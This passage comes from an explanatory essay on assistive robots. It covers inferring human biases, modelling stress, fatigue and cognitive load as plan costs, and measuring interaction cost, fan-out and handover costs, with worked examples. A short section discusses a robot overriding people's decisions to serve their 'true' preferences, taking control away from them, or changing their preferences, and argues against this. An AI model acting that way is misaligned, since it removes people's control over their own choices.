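| People are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| People plan alike on all tasks, and their wants are known on some | 89.5% |
| People plan alike on all tasks, and are close to optimal | 86.4% |
| People plan alike on all tasks | 2.6% |

The last row fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since the method learned almost nothing useful without an assumption about what people want or how competent they are. With either assumption, learning the bias worked better on average than assuming that people are optimal or noisily rational.

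Shah and colleagues were nonetheless cautious, because the neural network was a poor substitute for exact calculation. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planner that assumed this recovered 98% of the reward, compared with about 87% for learned planners. But the exact planner recovered less than 9% when the simulated person was optimal apart from random noise, and it averaged 72% across all 12 simulated people. So learning looks better than Shah and colleagues suggest if the designer doesn't know what kind of person the robot will meet, though the experiments included no real people.

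A known bias can help a robot infer what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole with a reward on either side of it. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger. An optimist risks falling in to reach the larger reward, and so reveals which one is larger. The robot can infer this only if it knows that the person is an optimist.

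Later research has concentrated on what happens when the robot's model of the person is wrong. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which is about training AI systems on human feedback, reviews methods that give less weight to choices in situations where people tend to err. It argues that these methods also discard the answers of people who avoided the error. A robot that ignored every choice between a motorway and residential streets would similarly lose the information in the second driver's choices.

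People may also still be learning. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a robot that watches someone improve over time. They prove that the robot can work out what the person wants in some settings, and that no such guarantee is possible in others.

Another reply is to collect evidence beyond ordinary behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves give the example of a poker player who might stay in a hand to win money or to flatter an attractive opponent by losing to him. If the player were a computer program, its code would show whether it was estimating its chances from the cards or from the opponent's manner. A robot can't inspect a person's reasoning this way, but it can ask questions or change the situation.

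*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out when changing the situation helps. In its model, a user repeatedly picks among options that succeed with unknown probabilities, and an observer sees only the picks. Suppose a route is on time on 80% of days and the user remembers half of the late days as punctual. The user then behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose route is on time on 90% of days, so the observer cannot tell the two apart, however long it watches. A vehicle has an advantage over this observer because it can time the routes itself.

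Confirmation bias, in which confident people discount bad news, is easier to detect by intervention. The observer makes the user's chosen option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with a strong enough confirmation bias keeps choosing it. The proof requires a user who starts out very confident, and the method can fail for biases that don't depend on what the user already believes. The method also involves deliberately giving the user bad results, which seems to conflict with the robot's goal of helping them.

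### The case for planning by a bias

None of these replies settles what the vehicle should do once it is fairly sure that the first driver is mistaken. An argument for charging 15 anyway could go like this:

1. The trip belongs to the driver, so the robot should respect the driver's view of it.
2. A driver who thinks the route is wrong may override it or stop using the vehicle.
3. A driver who thinks the route is wrong will have an unpleasant ride.
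4. The robot, and not the driver, may be the one with the wrong travel time.
5. The robot should therefore plan as if the driver's belief were true.

The first premise supports letting the driver decide. The vehicle can do that by treating "take the motorway" as a constraint that the driver can lift, without entering a false travel time in its cost function.

The second premise is about what the driver will do, so it belongs in the prediction. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the driver will make the vehicle turn back, which adds 8 minutes. The residential route is then expected to take 9 + 0.5 × 8 = 13 minutes, and the motorway is faster at 12. The robot chooses the route the driver prefers while still using the true times.

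Discomfort belongs in the cost function, so the third premise does justify a higher number, but that number should measure the discomfort. If sitting on a seemingly slow route is as bad as one extra minute of travel, the residential route has a cost of 10 and is still the better choice. It becomes the worse choice only if the discomfort is equivalent to more than three extra minutes.

The fourth premise seems the most serious. The robot may have timed the streets at noon, while the driver knows what traffic is like when the school opens. The robot may also have mistaken a dislike for a false belief. These possibilities are reasons for the robot to be less certain, but being less certain doesn't always lead to the same plan as adopting the driver's belief.

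For the second driver, the argument isn't needed. A cost of 14 already reflects what they want, and the vehicle should take the motorway.

### The case against

The opposing argument starts from the driver's own aims:

1. The first driver wants to arrive soon and cares about the route only for that reason.
2. The driver's belief about the residential route is false.
3. If the driver knew the true time, they would take that route and regard the earlier choice as a mistake.
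4. A helpful robot should aim for what the person would choose with correct beliefs.
5. The robot should therefore charge 9 for the residential route.

In the first driver's case, this argument seems right about which outcome is better. But it gives the robot no reason to overrule the second driver, because its first two premises are false for that driver.

The fourth premise is dangerous if the robot acts on it without limit. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot that did whatever best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. A robot could also change the person's preferences, which raises further problems. The robot must therefore still respect the driver's decision as a limit on what it may do, even when the driver is wrong about the facts.

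The third premise often fails for biases that aren't false beliefs. Alice would disown the doughnuts while at home, but at the shop door she would reject her earlier plan to walk past. Evans and colleagues treat undiscounted value as her real preference, which matches her view at home. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) makes a similar choice. In it, a machine helps a simulated person who discounts hyperbolically. The machine predicts the person's impatience but plans by scoring outcomes with a steady discount of 5% per step. That may be sensible, but the designer made the decision on the person's behalf.

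Attitudes to risk are harder still. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a problem about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. A robot has little basis for correcting a mistake if people can't agree on what the mistake is.

### A groundless fear

Some biases distort a person's belief about an experience and also make the experience worse. Suppose a passenger thinks a safe tunnel is likely to collapse. The tunnel takes 9 minutes and the surface road takes 12. Being frightened in the tunnel is as bad for the passenger as 5 extra minutes of travel, and the passenger would accept another 15 minutes to avoid the imagined danger.

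| What the robot charges for | Cost of the tunnel | Surface road takes 12 minutes | Surface road takes 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 9 | Tunnel | Tunnel |
| Time and fright | 14 | Surface | Tunnel |
| Time, fright and imagined danger | 29 | Surface | Surface |

A robot that dismissed the fear as irrational would take the tunnel on an ordinary day and make the passenger worse off. The passenger will be frightened even though the tunnel won't collapse, so the middle row has the right costs. Counting the fright is consistent with the argument against planning by a bias, because the passenger could accept that the tunnel is safe and still hate being in it.

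The case for respecting the person's decision applies here too. With a surface road of 20 minutes, the tunnel is the better choice in the middle row, but saving six minutes doesn't justify driving someone into a place where they expect to die, so the vehicle should let the passenger refuse.

### Telling the person

The robot can often tell the person the facts instead of choosing between serving a bias and overruling it. If it tells both drivers that the residential route takes 9 minutes and asks which way to go, the first will probably choose that route and the second the motorway. Asking lets the robot test the third premise of the case against, which it could otherwise only guess at, and leaves the decision with the driver.

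Whether telling the driver is worth the interruption depends on how sure the robot is. Let p be the probability that a driver is mistaken, like the first driver, rather than averse to the streets, like the second. Taking the motorway loses 3 minutes if the driver is mistaken, so the expected loss is 3p. Taking the streets loses the equivalent of 2 minutes if the driver dislikes them, so the expected loss is 2(1 − p). If the robot doesn't tell the driver, it should take the streets when p is above 0.4. If a message takes up half a minute's worth of attention and the driver then chooses well, telling them is better than either guess when p is between about 0.17 and 0.75. The range is wider for a daily trip, because one message can improve the choice on many mornings.

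Drivers may not believe the message. Biechy and colleagues prove that a person with confirmation bias can stay with a worse option forever, because they discount each bad result. The vehicle could offer to drive the residential route once and let the driver time it. This would be milder than making the motorway fail, though a very confident driver may dismiss a fast trip as luck.

Information also does less to correct biases that don't come from ignorance. Most of Kwon and colleagues' participants stopped at the light even when they knew the odds, so a robot that had told them the odds should probably have let them stop. The passenger may still be frightened after reading the tunnel's safety record. Beth already knows about her weakness for doughnuts, and a reminder at the shop door would only annoy her. A vehicle would help her by asking, before they leave, where she wants to eat, and then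 taking a road that doesn't pass the shop.

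## Emotions, stress and fatigue as changing costs

Fear, stress, hurry and fatigue come and go, and while they last, the same action can have a higher cost for the same person. For the passenger who was afraid of the tunnel, the fright was as bad as five extra minutes of travel, but that cost disappears if the fear passes. A preference, such as the delivery driver's dislike of residential streets, stays much the same from one trip to the next.

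### A cost for each state

A planner can represent the effects of emotions, stress and fatigue with a state-dependent cost c(a, h), where a is an action and h is the person's hidden state. In the model by Patel and Chernova, the hidden state changes how much a goal is worth, so a meal is worth more to someone who is hungry, but it doesn't affect the cost of an action. A robot that plans dinner also needs to account for the higher cost of cooking when the person is tired.

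Suppose a basket of laundry has to go upstairs, where someone will fold it. Let f be Bob's fatigue, from 0 (fresh) to 1 (exhausted). Carrying the basket costs him 1 + 4f, folding costs 1 + f, and waiting (a no-op) costs 2 − f, since a rest is more welcome when he is tired. Each job takes one step, Bob waits while the robot works, and only his costs count.

| Who does what | Bob is fresh (f = 0.1) | Bob is tired (f = 0.4) |
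|---|---|---|
| Bob carries and folds | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Robot carries, Bob folds | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Robot carries and folds | 3.8 | 3.2 |

Bob should do both the carrying and the folding when he is fresh, and leave the carrying to the robot when he is tired. He should hand over the carrying at f = 0.2, where carrying and waiting have the same cost for him, and the folding when f reaches 0.5.

Hurry, by contrast, raises the cost of waiting, so a planner whose only information about Bob's state is that he is "under strain" can't determine whether a pause would help him.

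*A Learning Based Optimal Human Robot Collaboration with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2017) gives a planner costs of this kind. Working has a higher cost when the person is very tired, and idling has a higher cost when they are fresh. Each action the person takes may raise their fatigue by one level, and each idle step may lower it. The planner can therefore take into account that carrying the basket leaves Bob more tired for the folding.

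### How strain builds up and fades

Many planners assume the rates at which people tire and recover. *Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics* (Wang, Xiao and Mueller, 2026) set out to measure them. Its 16 participants built wooden wall panels for an hour, rested for half an hour, and then did both again. In one of the two sessions, a robot arm placed some of the timber and drove some of the screws. Participants did mental arithmetic while building, and they searched a screen for targets between spells of building. They rated their mental and physical effort every six minutes while working and every three minutes while resting.

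During rest, the ratings fell quickly at first and then more slowly, following the curve

y(t) = a + b × e^(−kt)

Here a is the level at which the person settles, b is how far above it they start, and k is the speed of recovery. For mental effort, this curve fitted better than a straight line for all 16 participants in the first rest and 15 in the second. For physical effort, it fitted better for 14 in the first rest and 13 in the second. During work, neither the curve nor the line was consistently better.

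The shape of the recovery curve affects when Bob should take his jobs back. Suppose he stops work with a mental effort of 70 on the study's 150-point scale, a is 10, and k is 0.1 per minute. His effort falls to 32 after ten minutes and 13 after thirty. A planner that modelled recovery as steady over the half hour would predict 51 after ten minutes and would keep the robot on Bob's jobs longer than necessary.

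Wang and colleagues have not yet built these curves into a planner, and their participants were mostly young students. To turn an effort rating into an action cost, someone still has to decide how much delay to accept in exchange for lowering the rating by ten points.

### From a heartbeat to a new plan

Some robots estimate a person's state from sensors instead. Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2024), in *PRO-MIND*, describe a robot arm that changes how it moves according to signs of stress in the person beside it:

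1. **Signal.** A chest strap measures the intervals between heartbeats, which the system averages every 30 seconds. A camera tracks the person's upper body and gaze.
2. **Estimated state.** The system treats shorter intervals than the person has at rest as a sign of stress. It also looks for frantic movements and self-touching.
3. **Changed weight.** The system has 15 versions of each movement, from the smoothest to the fastest. Rising stress shifts the choice towards smoothness.
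4. **New plan.** The arm follows the chosen version. It also keeps further away when the person is looking elsewhere or seems to be under mental strain.

If the average interval drops from a resting value of 0.85 seconds to 0.79, the robot moves two versions towards the smooth end. With the published settings, an equal rise moves it six versions towards the fast end, so it speeds up more readily than it slows down. This difference may be an error, because the paper is inconsistent about which of the two thresholds is larger.

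Twenty-four people sorted objects for recycling with the robot under three conditions:

| Robot's movement | Boxes per minute | Errors per box |
|---|---|---|
| Always fastest | 2.17 | 0.27 |
| Always smoothest | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Adapted to the person | 1.64 | 0.02 |

The adaptive robot kept about three quarters of the fastest robot's output and had as few errors as the smoothest. Heart measurements also showed significantly less stress than with the fastest robot. However, the errors included cases where the person didn't put an object down in time for the robot, which happens more often when the robot is fast. The experiment also had no condition with a constant medium speed, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from sensing stress rather than from avoiding the two extremes.

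Each of these steps can fail. For example, a person's pulse can rise because of heat or exertion rather than anything the robot did. But leaving out physiological sensors is also risky. In *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions*, Chen, Wang and Deng (2026) tested people on a tracing task under 18 combinations of heat, noise and light. People kept their performance steady by working harder physiologically, which a robot that measured only speed and errors would miss.

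The second link can fail because demanding conditions aren't the same as felt stress. In a study of 29 people answering questions on a screen, *Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load* (2026) found that the difficulty and time pressure the researchers set diverged from what participants reported feeling. An estimator trained to recognise hard questions may therefore fail to detect stress.

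The accuracy the estimate needs depends on the decision. Suppose Bob is fresh on half of his laundry evenings and tired on the other half. A planner that uses his average costs always has the robot carry the basket, at a cost of 3.0. A planner that always identifies his state correctly has an average cost of 2.75. If it misidentifies his state with probability e, its average cost is 2.75 + 0.75e, which is below 3.0 only when it is right more than two thirds of the time. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) cites accuracies of 68% and 69% for inferring trust from heart signals and skin conductance. Fatigue may be easier or harder to infer than trust, but at 68% accuracy the planner would save Bob only 0.01 per evening.

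The third link depends on the designer's judgement, since no fact about the heart determines how much a robot should slow down when the interval between beats shortens by 0.02 seconds. The last link fails if the new plan doesn't help. In the recycling task, the smoothest robot left people significantly more frustrated than the adaptive one did, and over half of them called the smoothest robot unnecessarily slow. *OpenZilo* (2026) argues for separating the estimate, the robot's response and the outcome. It cites an experiment by Rani and Sarkar in which a robot adapted to recorded signals. Such a test can show that the robot responds as designed, but not that its response helps anyone, because the recorded person can't react to it.

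### Reaction time in a handover

Heart signals aren't the only evidence of how a person is coping. Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues, in *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning*, used reaction time and attention to adjust how a robot hands over a mug. Their score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

score = (mental comfort + physical comfort + energy saved by the robot) / 3

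mental comfort = ((1 − reaction time) + attention) / 2

Reaction time is the fraction of the robot's movement that passes before the person starts to move. If someone starts two seconds into a five-second handover, their reaction time is 0.4. If their average attention to the mug is 0.8, their mental comfort is ((1 − 0.4) + 0.8) / 2 = 0.7. If the handover takes eight seconds instead, mental comfort rises to 0.775, even though the person still takes two seconds to react.

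The robot chose among 12 combinations of three mug orientations, two distances and two speeds. It tried each one once, then favoured those with high average scores while still testing uncertain ones. Across 12 participants, the median score was 10.6% higher for the combinations it settled on than for its other attempts. Since the robot picked those combinations for their high scores, comparing them with people's stated preferences is a better test. The orientation matched for 7 of the 12 participants, and distance and speed for 9 each. Guessing would match orientation for about 4 participants, and distance and speed for about 6 each, so the signals carried some information about preferences, though the sample is small.

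The signals are momentary, but the robot learns something closer to a standing preference from them. It keeps an average score for each combination, so if one has averaged 0.8 over twenty tries and then scores 0.5 because the person is tired, the average falls only to about 0.79. The robot took on average about seven minutes and 21 handovers to match at least two of a person's stated preferences, which is too slow to respond to a brief fright.

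### A price on stress or a limit

*Human-Robot Collaboration* (Messeri, Zanchettin and Rocco, 2021) treats the conflict between stress and productivity as a game. One player aims to keep the worker's stress low and the other aims for high output, and each can either adapt to the other or not. The robot looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome in which neither player could do better by changing only its own choice. A learning rule then adjusts the robot's pace, rewarding changes according to their effect on stress and output.

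According to Politecnico di Milano's *Cobots*, the laboratory's summary of the work, only this robot achieved both the highest productivity and a significant reduction in stress in an assembly task. The alternatives were a robot that followed the worker's pace and one that only pushed for output. The summary gives no figures for either effect. An equilibrium also isn't always the best compromise, because both players may gain by changing together.

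A simpler design adds stress to the plan cost with a weight, and another sets a limit on stress. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) reviews planners of both kinds, including one that reassigns tasks to the robot when a worker's estimated fatigue exceeds a safe level and returns them when the worker recovers.

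The two designs can choose different plans. In this example, the first planner minimises minutes plus twice the peak stress, and the second minimises minutes while keeping peak stress at or below 6:

| Situation | Fast robot | Slow robot | Price on stress | Limit on stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm worker, short job | 10 min, stress 5 | 12 min, stress 2 | Slow | Fast |
| Tense worker, short job | 10 min, stress 8 | 12 min, stress 5 | Slow | Slow |
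| Tense worker, long job | 40 min, stress 8 | 48 min, stress 5 | Fast | Slow |

With the calm worker, the limit allows the fast robot because stress stays below 6, even though avoiding that stress would take only two more minutes. On the long job, the stress penalty still favors the fast robot, despite the high stress, because it saves eight minutes. Penalizing every minute of stress instead of only the peak could reverse that choice.

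A planner can use both a limit to prevent harm that no saving of time could justify and a penalty in its cost function for ordinary discomfort. If it uses a limit on fatigue, it also needs a lower threshold that fatigue must fall below before the robot hands work back to the person. Otherwise, a worker whose fatigue hovers around the limit will keep swapping jobs with the robot.

PRO-MIND fits neither design exactly. Lagomarsino and colleagues' review describes it as maximising productivity while keeping stress below a limit, but PRO-MIND only shifts towards smoother motion as stress rises. It doesn't guarantee that stress will stay below any particular level, because even the smoothest motion may still be stressful.

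### Ambiguous signals, slow plans and privacy

A rise in heart rate doesn't identify an emotion. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) interprets it as higher "stress, anger, anxiety and/or fear", and *Designing Task-Induced Arousal* (2026) cautions that its method for raising workload, urgency and bodily activation doesn't produce stress in the broadest sense. The robot doesn't need to identify the emotion if the same action would help whatever the likely cause. But someone who is afraid of a fast robot wants it to slow down, while someone who is angry at a slow one wants it to speed up. The robot could make a small change and see whether the signal falls, or ask the person.

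Another objection is that a person's state may change before the robot can adjust its plan. With the adaptive robot, a box took roughly 37 seconds, so by the time a 30-second average shows stress, the box that caused it may be nearly done. Lagomarsino and colleagues added the camera partly because heart data alone showed stress late. The delay matters less for fatigue, which builds up and fades over many minutes in the wall-panel study. A robot could therefore adjust its speed for brief stress and change who does which job only for fatigue.

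Monitoring is also intrusive. The recycling task required a chest strap and a camera pointed at the worker, and participants in the handover study wore a motion-capture suit. In the laundry example, even a perfect estimate of Bob's fatigue saves him only 0.25 per evening, so he is better off without a sensor if wearing it bothers him more than that. The robot could instead estimate his fatigue from how long he has been working, or he could tell it that he is tired.

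Employees may find it hard to refuse a sensor, and a record of who gets stressed could be used against them. Deleting the data promptly reduces that risk, but the plans can still be unfair. If a planner shifts work away from whoever is most tired, the person who tires least may end up doing the most work. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) notes that planning with personal fatigue models raises the question of how to divide work fairly.

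### Emotions other than stress

Freedman and colleagues mention emotions in general, but nearly all of this research concerns stress, fatigue or discomfort. Lagomarsino and colleagues' review groups methods for dividing work according to whether they consider physical load, cognitive load and preferences, task complexity, or a combination of criteria. It has no group for other emotions. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* finds few studies even of planners that adapt to reduce monotony.

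*OpenZilo* describes one exception, VITA, a robot that coaches people on mental well-being. It personalises its sessions based on how long a person speaks and how positive or negative their facial expression is. But it uses emotion to guide a conversation, not to decide who should do a job. A robot that helps someone put on their shoes may embarrass them, and managing alone may make them proud. Either feeling could matter more to them than the effort saved, but none of the planners above includes a cost for either.

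## The mental work of managing a robot

A person who hands a job to a robot still has to tell it what to do, answer its questions, keep an eye on it and correct its mistakes, all of which takes attention away from whatever else they are doing. The total burden is the *interaction cost*, and for a small job it can exceed the saving. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot might be more helpful if it left alone the tasks that would add to the load of managing it. To find those tasks, a planner needs to know how much load the robot causes and how much the person minds it.

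### Measuring cognitive load

Cognitive load differs from both physical effort and time. Carrying a laundry basket upstairs takes physical effort but little thought, and standing by an oven takes time but little effort or thought. Working out why a robot has stopped in the hallway may take only 30 seconds and no physical effort, yet it can occupy a person's full attention.

Researchers often measure load with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In its simpler version, the overall score is the average of the six. Suppose Bob supervises a robot and rates the mental demand at 80 and everything else at 20. He then carries the laundry and rates the physical demand at 80 and everything else at 20. Both jobs score 30, so a planner that used only the overall score couldn't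 tell them apart.

Another method gives the person a secondary task and measures how much worse they do it while managing the robot. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, list mental arithmetic, staged phone conversations, sorting objects and reading email as possible tasks. If Bob solves 12 sums a minute on his own and 9 while supervising the robot, supervision takes up roughly a quarter of his capacity. But the sums also add to his load, and he may keep up his arithmetic by neglecting the robot.

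Physiological measures include heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements. They have the same weakness as the stress sensors described earlier, since a pulse also rises with exertion. Olsen and Goodrich add that eye trackers are hard to use in many places where robots are useful, and that an observer can't tell whether a user is concentrating on the robot or daydreaming.

### What the person has to do

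For Bob, who is writing a letter while a robot tidies the kitchen, managing the robot could involve six kinds of work:

| Demand | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructing | Bob tells the robot which dishes to put away |
| Answering | The robot asks whether the chipped mug is rubbish |
| Teaching | Bob shows it where the new pans go |
| Monitoring | He looks up now and then to see what it is doing |
| Correcting | He takes the plates out of the wrong cupboard |
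| Resuming | He rereads his last paragraph to find his place |

Teaching is unusual because its benefit comes later. If showing the robot the pan cupboard takes 10 units of Bob's effort and saves him 0.5 units every evening, he recovers that effort after 20 evenings. A planner that evaluates only tonight's plan would never ask for the lesson.

Olsen and Goodrich divide the user's work into four mental steps: choosing which robot or task to attend to, working out its situation, planning what it should do, and translating that plan into commands. They think physical effort is rarely the main part, even of giving commands. Working out the situation is probably the largest obstacle to managing many robots, however capable the robots are. Software can choose which robot the user attends to, but this may make it harder for the user to work out that robot's situation, because they don't know why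 the software chose it.

Giving robots more autonomy doesn't necessarily reduce this work. *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination* (IJtsma and Hargis, 2026) cites studies in which more autonomy often created new demands for supervision and coordination. People had to monitor and redirect the robots, diagnose failures and pass on the robots' information to others. They also had to make their own actions predictable to the robots.

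According to IJtsma and Hargis, people coordinate more thoroughly when their workload is low and switch to methods that take less effort when it is high. An interaction cost measured with an unhurried user may therefore be wrong for a busy one, who will check the robot less often and miss more of its mistakes.

### Attention demand and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich proposed several linked measures of how much attention a robot needs. *Neglect tolerance* (NT) is how long the robot keeps working acceptably after the person stops attending to it. *Interaction effort* (IE) is what it takes to get the robot going again, which in the simplest version is the time the person spends. *Robot attention demand* is the share of the person's time that the robot uses up:

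RAD = IE / (IE + NT)

The rest is *free time*, 1 − RAD. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, note a trend towards using it to manage more robots. *Fan-out* estimates how many similar robots one person can run at once:

FO = 1 / RAD = (IE + NT) / IE

If a robot vacuum cleaner runs for 12 minutes before it gets stuck, and Bob needs 3 minutes to free it and restart it, its attention demand is 3/15, or 0.2. That leaves Bob 80% of his time and gives a fan-out of 5. Either doubling the neglect tolerance to 24 minutes or halving the interaction effort to 1.5 minutes raises the fan-out to 9, because fan-out depends only on the ratio of the two.

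The two quantities can also rise together. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that works alone for a long time but accepts instructions only as statements in formal logic. If the vacuum cleaner ran for 60 minutes but took 20 minutes to instruct, its attention demand would rise from 0.2 to 0.25.

The fan-out formula treats interaction effort as the same however many robots there are. Suppose instead that every extra vacuum cleaner adds half a minute to each interaction, because Bob has to work out which one needs him. With three machines, each interaction takes 4 minutes, so he can serve two of them in 8 minutes while the third runs for 12. With four, each interaction takes 4.5 minutes and serving three of them takes 13.5, longer than the fourth can run, so machines start to stand idle. Bob can therefore keep only three machines going, instead of the five the formula gives.

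A second version of fan-out can give slightly different numbers. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide *activity time*, the time a robot makes progress after a command, by interaction time. If Bob's vacuum cleaner stands still while he deals with it, the result is 12/3 = 4 instead of 5. Both numbers are right, because Bob can keep five machines in rotation, with four cleaning while he attends to the fifth. The versions agree if the robot keeps working during the interaction.

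### Tests of fan-out

Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots that searched mazes for targets. The "simple" robots stopped at every obstacle, the "bounce" robots slid around small ones, and the "plan" robots worked out a route within a limited sensor range. All three had the same controls. In each competition, eight people ran eight races for cash prizes, with 18 robots and 10 targets in each maze. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots making progress, then calculated interaction effort from fan-out and activity time.

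| Robot | Fan-out | Fan-out with fewer obstacles | Interaction effort | Interaction effort on a small display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 3.06 | 4.48 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.77 | 3.47 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 9.09 | 2.88 | 3.63 |

If the formula is right, interaction effort should depend on the controls and not on how clever the robot is. Interaction effort did not differ significantly between the robots on the ordinary display. A smaller display, which forced people to scroll, raised it by 25–46%. The rise was largest for the simple robots, which doesn't fit the formula. People spent most of their time dragging these robots about and had almost none left over, so the work itself had changed.

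Another competition varied the robots' speed. As the bounce robots went from speed 3 to speed 12, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.82 and interaction effort fell from 3.51 to 2.51. This supports the idea that each interaction takes more effort when there are more robots to keep track of. It also shows why fan-out can't be used as a measure of helpfulness, since slowing a robot down raises its fan-out without finishing the job any sooner.

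Before Olsen and Wood offered cash prizes, they paid people simply to take part, and many ran fewer robots than they evidently could. Supervising several robots was more mentally demanding than supervising one. Fan-out in the races therefore measures how many robots people can manage when they try hard, which may be well above the number they would choose to manage at home.

A robot's planner can lower its attention demand too. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a search-and-rescue experiment in which fan-out was 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. By the formula, the robot that could plan took up about 43% of a person's time and the other took up about 60%, a statistically significant difference.

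All these measures capture time better than mental effort. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020), a review, notes that in practice researchers measure interaction effort as interaction time. A minute spent watching a robot vacuum then counts the same as a minute spent working out why it keeps getting caught in the curtains.

### The cost of a handover

Attention demand is a fraction, and a planner needs a cost. In the driving example, a motorway segment costs the driver 1, doing nothing costs 2 and a residential segment costs 4. The vehicle saves the driver 6 by taking over the three residential segments, as long as changing drivers is free. In practice the driver has to check that the vehicle has taken control, and later look up, work out what the traffic is doing and take the wheel again. If each handover costs h and the plan has k of them, then

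net helpfulness = 6 − kh

The vehicle breaks even when h = 6/k. If the residential segments are continuous, the driver hands over control once and takes it back once, so k is 2. If motorway driving separates the segments, k is 6. The table also includes two variations.

| Route and plan | Saving before handovers | Handovers | Net gain at 1.5 each | Break-even cost of a handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
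| One stretch in the middle of the trip | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Three separate segments | 6 | 6 | −3 | 1 |
| One stretch at the end of the trip | 6 | 1 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Three segments, each one motorway segment apart, and the vehicle keeps the wheel throughout | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If each handover costs 1.5, the same three segments give a gain of 3 when they are adjacent and a loss of 3 when they are all separated. A lone residential segment saves 2 but its two handovers cost 3, so the vehicle should leave it to the driver. Two in a row save 4 for the same handover cost, so the vehicle should take them over. The earlier rule, that the robot should take over exactly the actions that cost more than a no-op, therefore fails once handovers have a cost.

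In the last row, the vehicle also drives the two motorway segments between takeovers. The driver is bored for those two segments, which costs 2, but avoids four handovers that would have cost 6, for a net saving of 4. One continuous takeover is better than three separate ones whenever a handover costs more than 0.5. If each gap contains two motorway segments, the saving drops to 2 and the break-even handover cost rises to 1, so keeping the vehicle in control throughout is no longer enough to make the plan worthwhile.

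To find such plans, the planner has to record who is driving, because the cost of a step now depends on the step before it. It may also need a cost for monitoring. Suppose the driver doesn't trust the vehicle in residential streets and watches it closely, which raises the cost of sitting idle there from 2 to 3. The saving on the continuous stretch then falls from 6 to 3, which equals the cost of two handovers at 1.5 each.

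The figure of 1.5 is invented, and none of the usual measures of load would supply a real one. NASA-TLX might show that handovers are demanding, but not how much extra driving the driver would accept to avoid one. The vehicle could ask the driver this directly. If the driver would accept up to three extra motorway segments to avoid two handovers, each handover is equivalent to 1.5 segments. The true figure probably varies, since a driver who has been reading for half an hour has more to catch up on than one who looked away for a minute.

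Questions from a robot work in much the same way. If Bob needs 5 seconds to answer a question and another 20 to find his place in the letter again, three separate questions take 75 seconds of his time, while three asked together take 35.

### Unrequested help

A robot that decides for itself what to do saves the person from having to instruct it. Patel and Chernova argue that only unprompted help fully relieves people of the mental burden of delegating. But the person may then have to work out what the robot is doing. A study at Arizona State University, *A Human Factors Analysis of Proactive Support in Human-robot Teaming* (Zhang, Narayanan and colleagues, 2015), tested whether this raises the person's mental load by comparing two versions of a simulated rescue robot called Mary.

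Sixteen students took part, eight with each version. Each student steered a second robot through a damaged office building, seeing only what its cameras showed, while Mary worked autonomously. Together they had to find two casualties, one critically injured, take them to medical rooms and fetch medical kits. Only the student could treat the casualties, by solving puzzles within two minutes.

Both versions of Mary chose goals that would fit in with the student's. The ordinary version knew the student's goal only if the student reported it. The proactive version could also infer it from what she and two security cameras saw. For each possible goal, she compared the cost of the best plan that included the observed actions with the cost of the best plan that didn't. If the difference is Δ, the probability of the observations given that goal is

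1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where β sets how strongly the cost difference counts. With β at 1, suppose that avoiding the observed corridor would add 3 to the cost of reaching the medical room but nothing to the cost of fetching a kit. The probabilities are 0.95 and 0.5. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the medical room now has a probability of about 66%. Once a goal was likely enough, Mary took it off her own list and, for example, fetched a kit for the casualty the student was carrying.

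Teams with the proactive Mary finished the whole task significantly sooner but didn't treat the critically injured casualty significantly sooner. Students reported their goals to her far less often and received fewer updates from her. They also stopped her less often and had fewer conflicts with her over goals, though neither difference was significant. They rated her significantly more likable and effective.

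Students with the proactive Mary reported a slightly higher mental workload in the questionnaire, but they did better on the puzzles, which suggests that they had more attention to spare. The difference in reported workload could easily be due to chance (p = 0.404), so it doesn't confirm the hypothesis that proactive help raises workload, although Zhang, Narayanan and colleagues say it does. It doesn't rule out an increase either, because a study with eight people in each group can reliably detect only a very large difference, of about one and a half standard deviations.

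The evidence for the puzzle result is also weaker than reported. The paper gives p < 0.01, but the test statistic, F(1,14) = 4.64, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05. Some of the other reported p-values are too small for their test statistics as well.

The study compared two helpful robots, one that had to be told the student's goal and one that could guess it. In this task, coping with the robot's guesses seems to have been less work than telling it the goal. Zhang, Narayanan and colleagues caution that this could change in more complex tasks, where people have to adapt to the robot more often.

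### Surprises and interruptions

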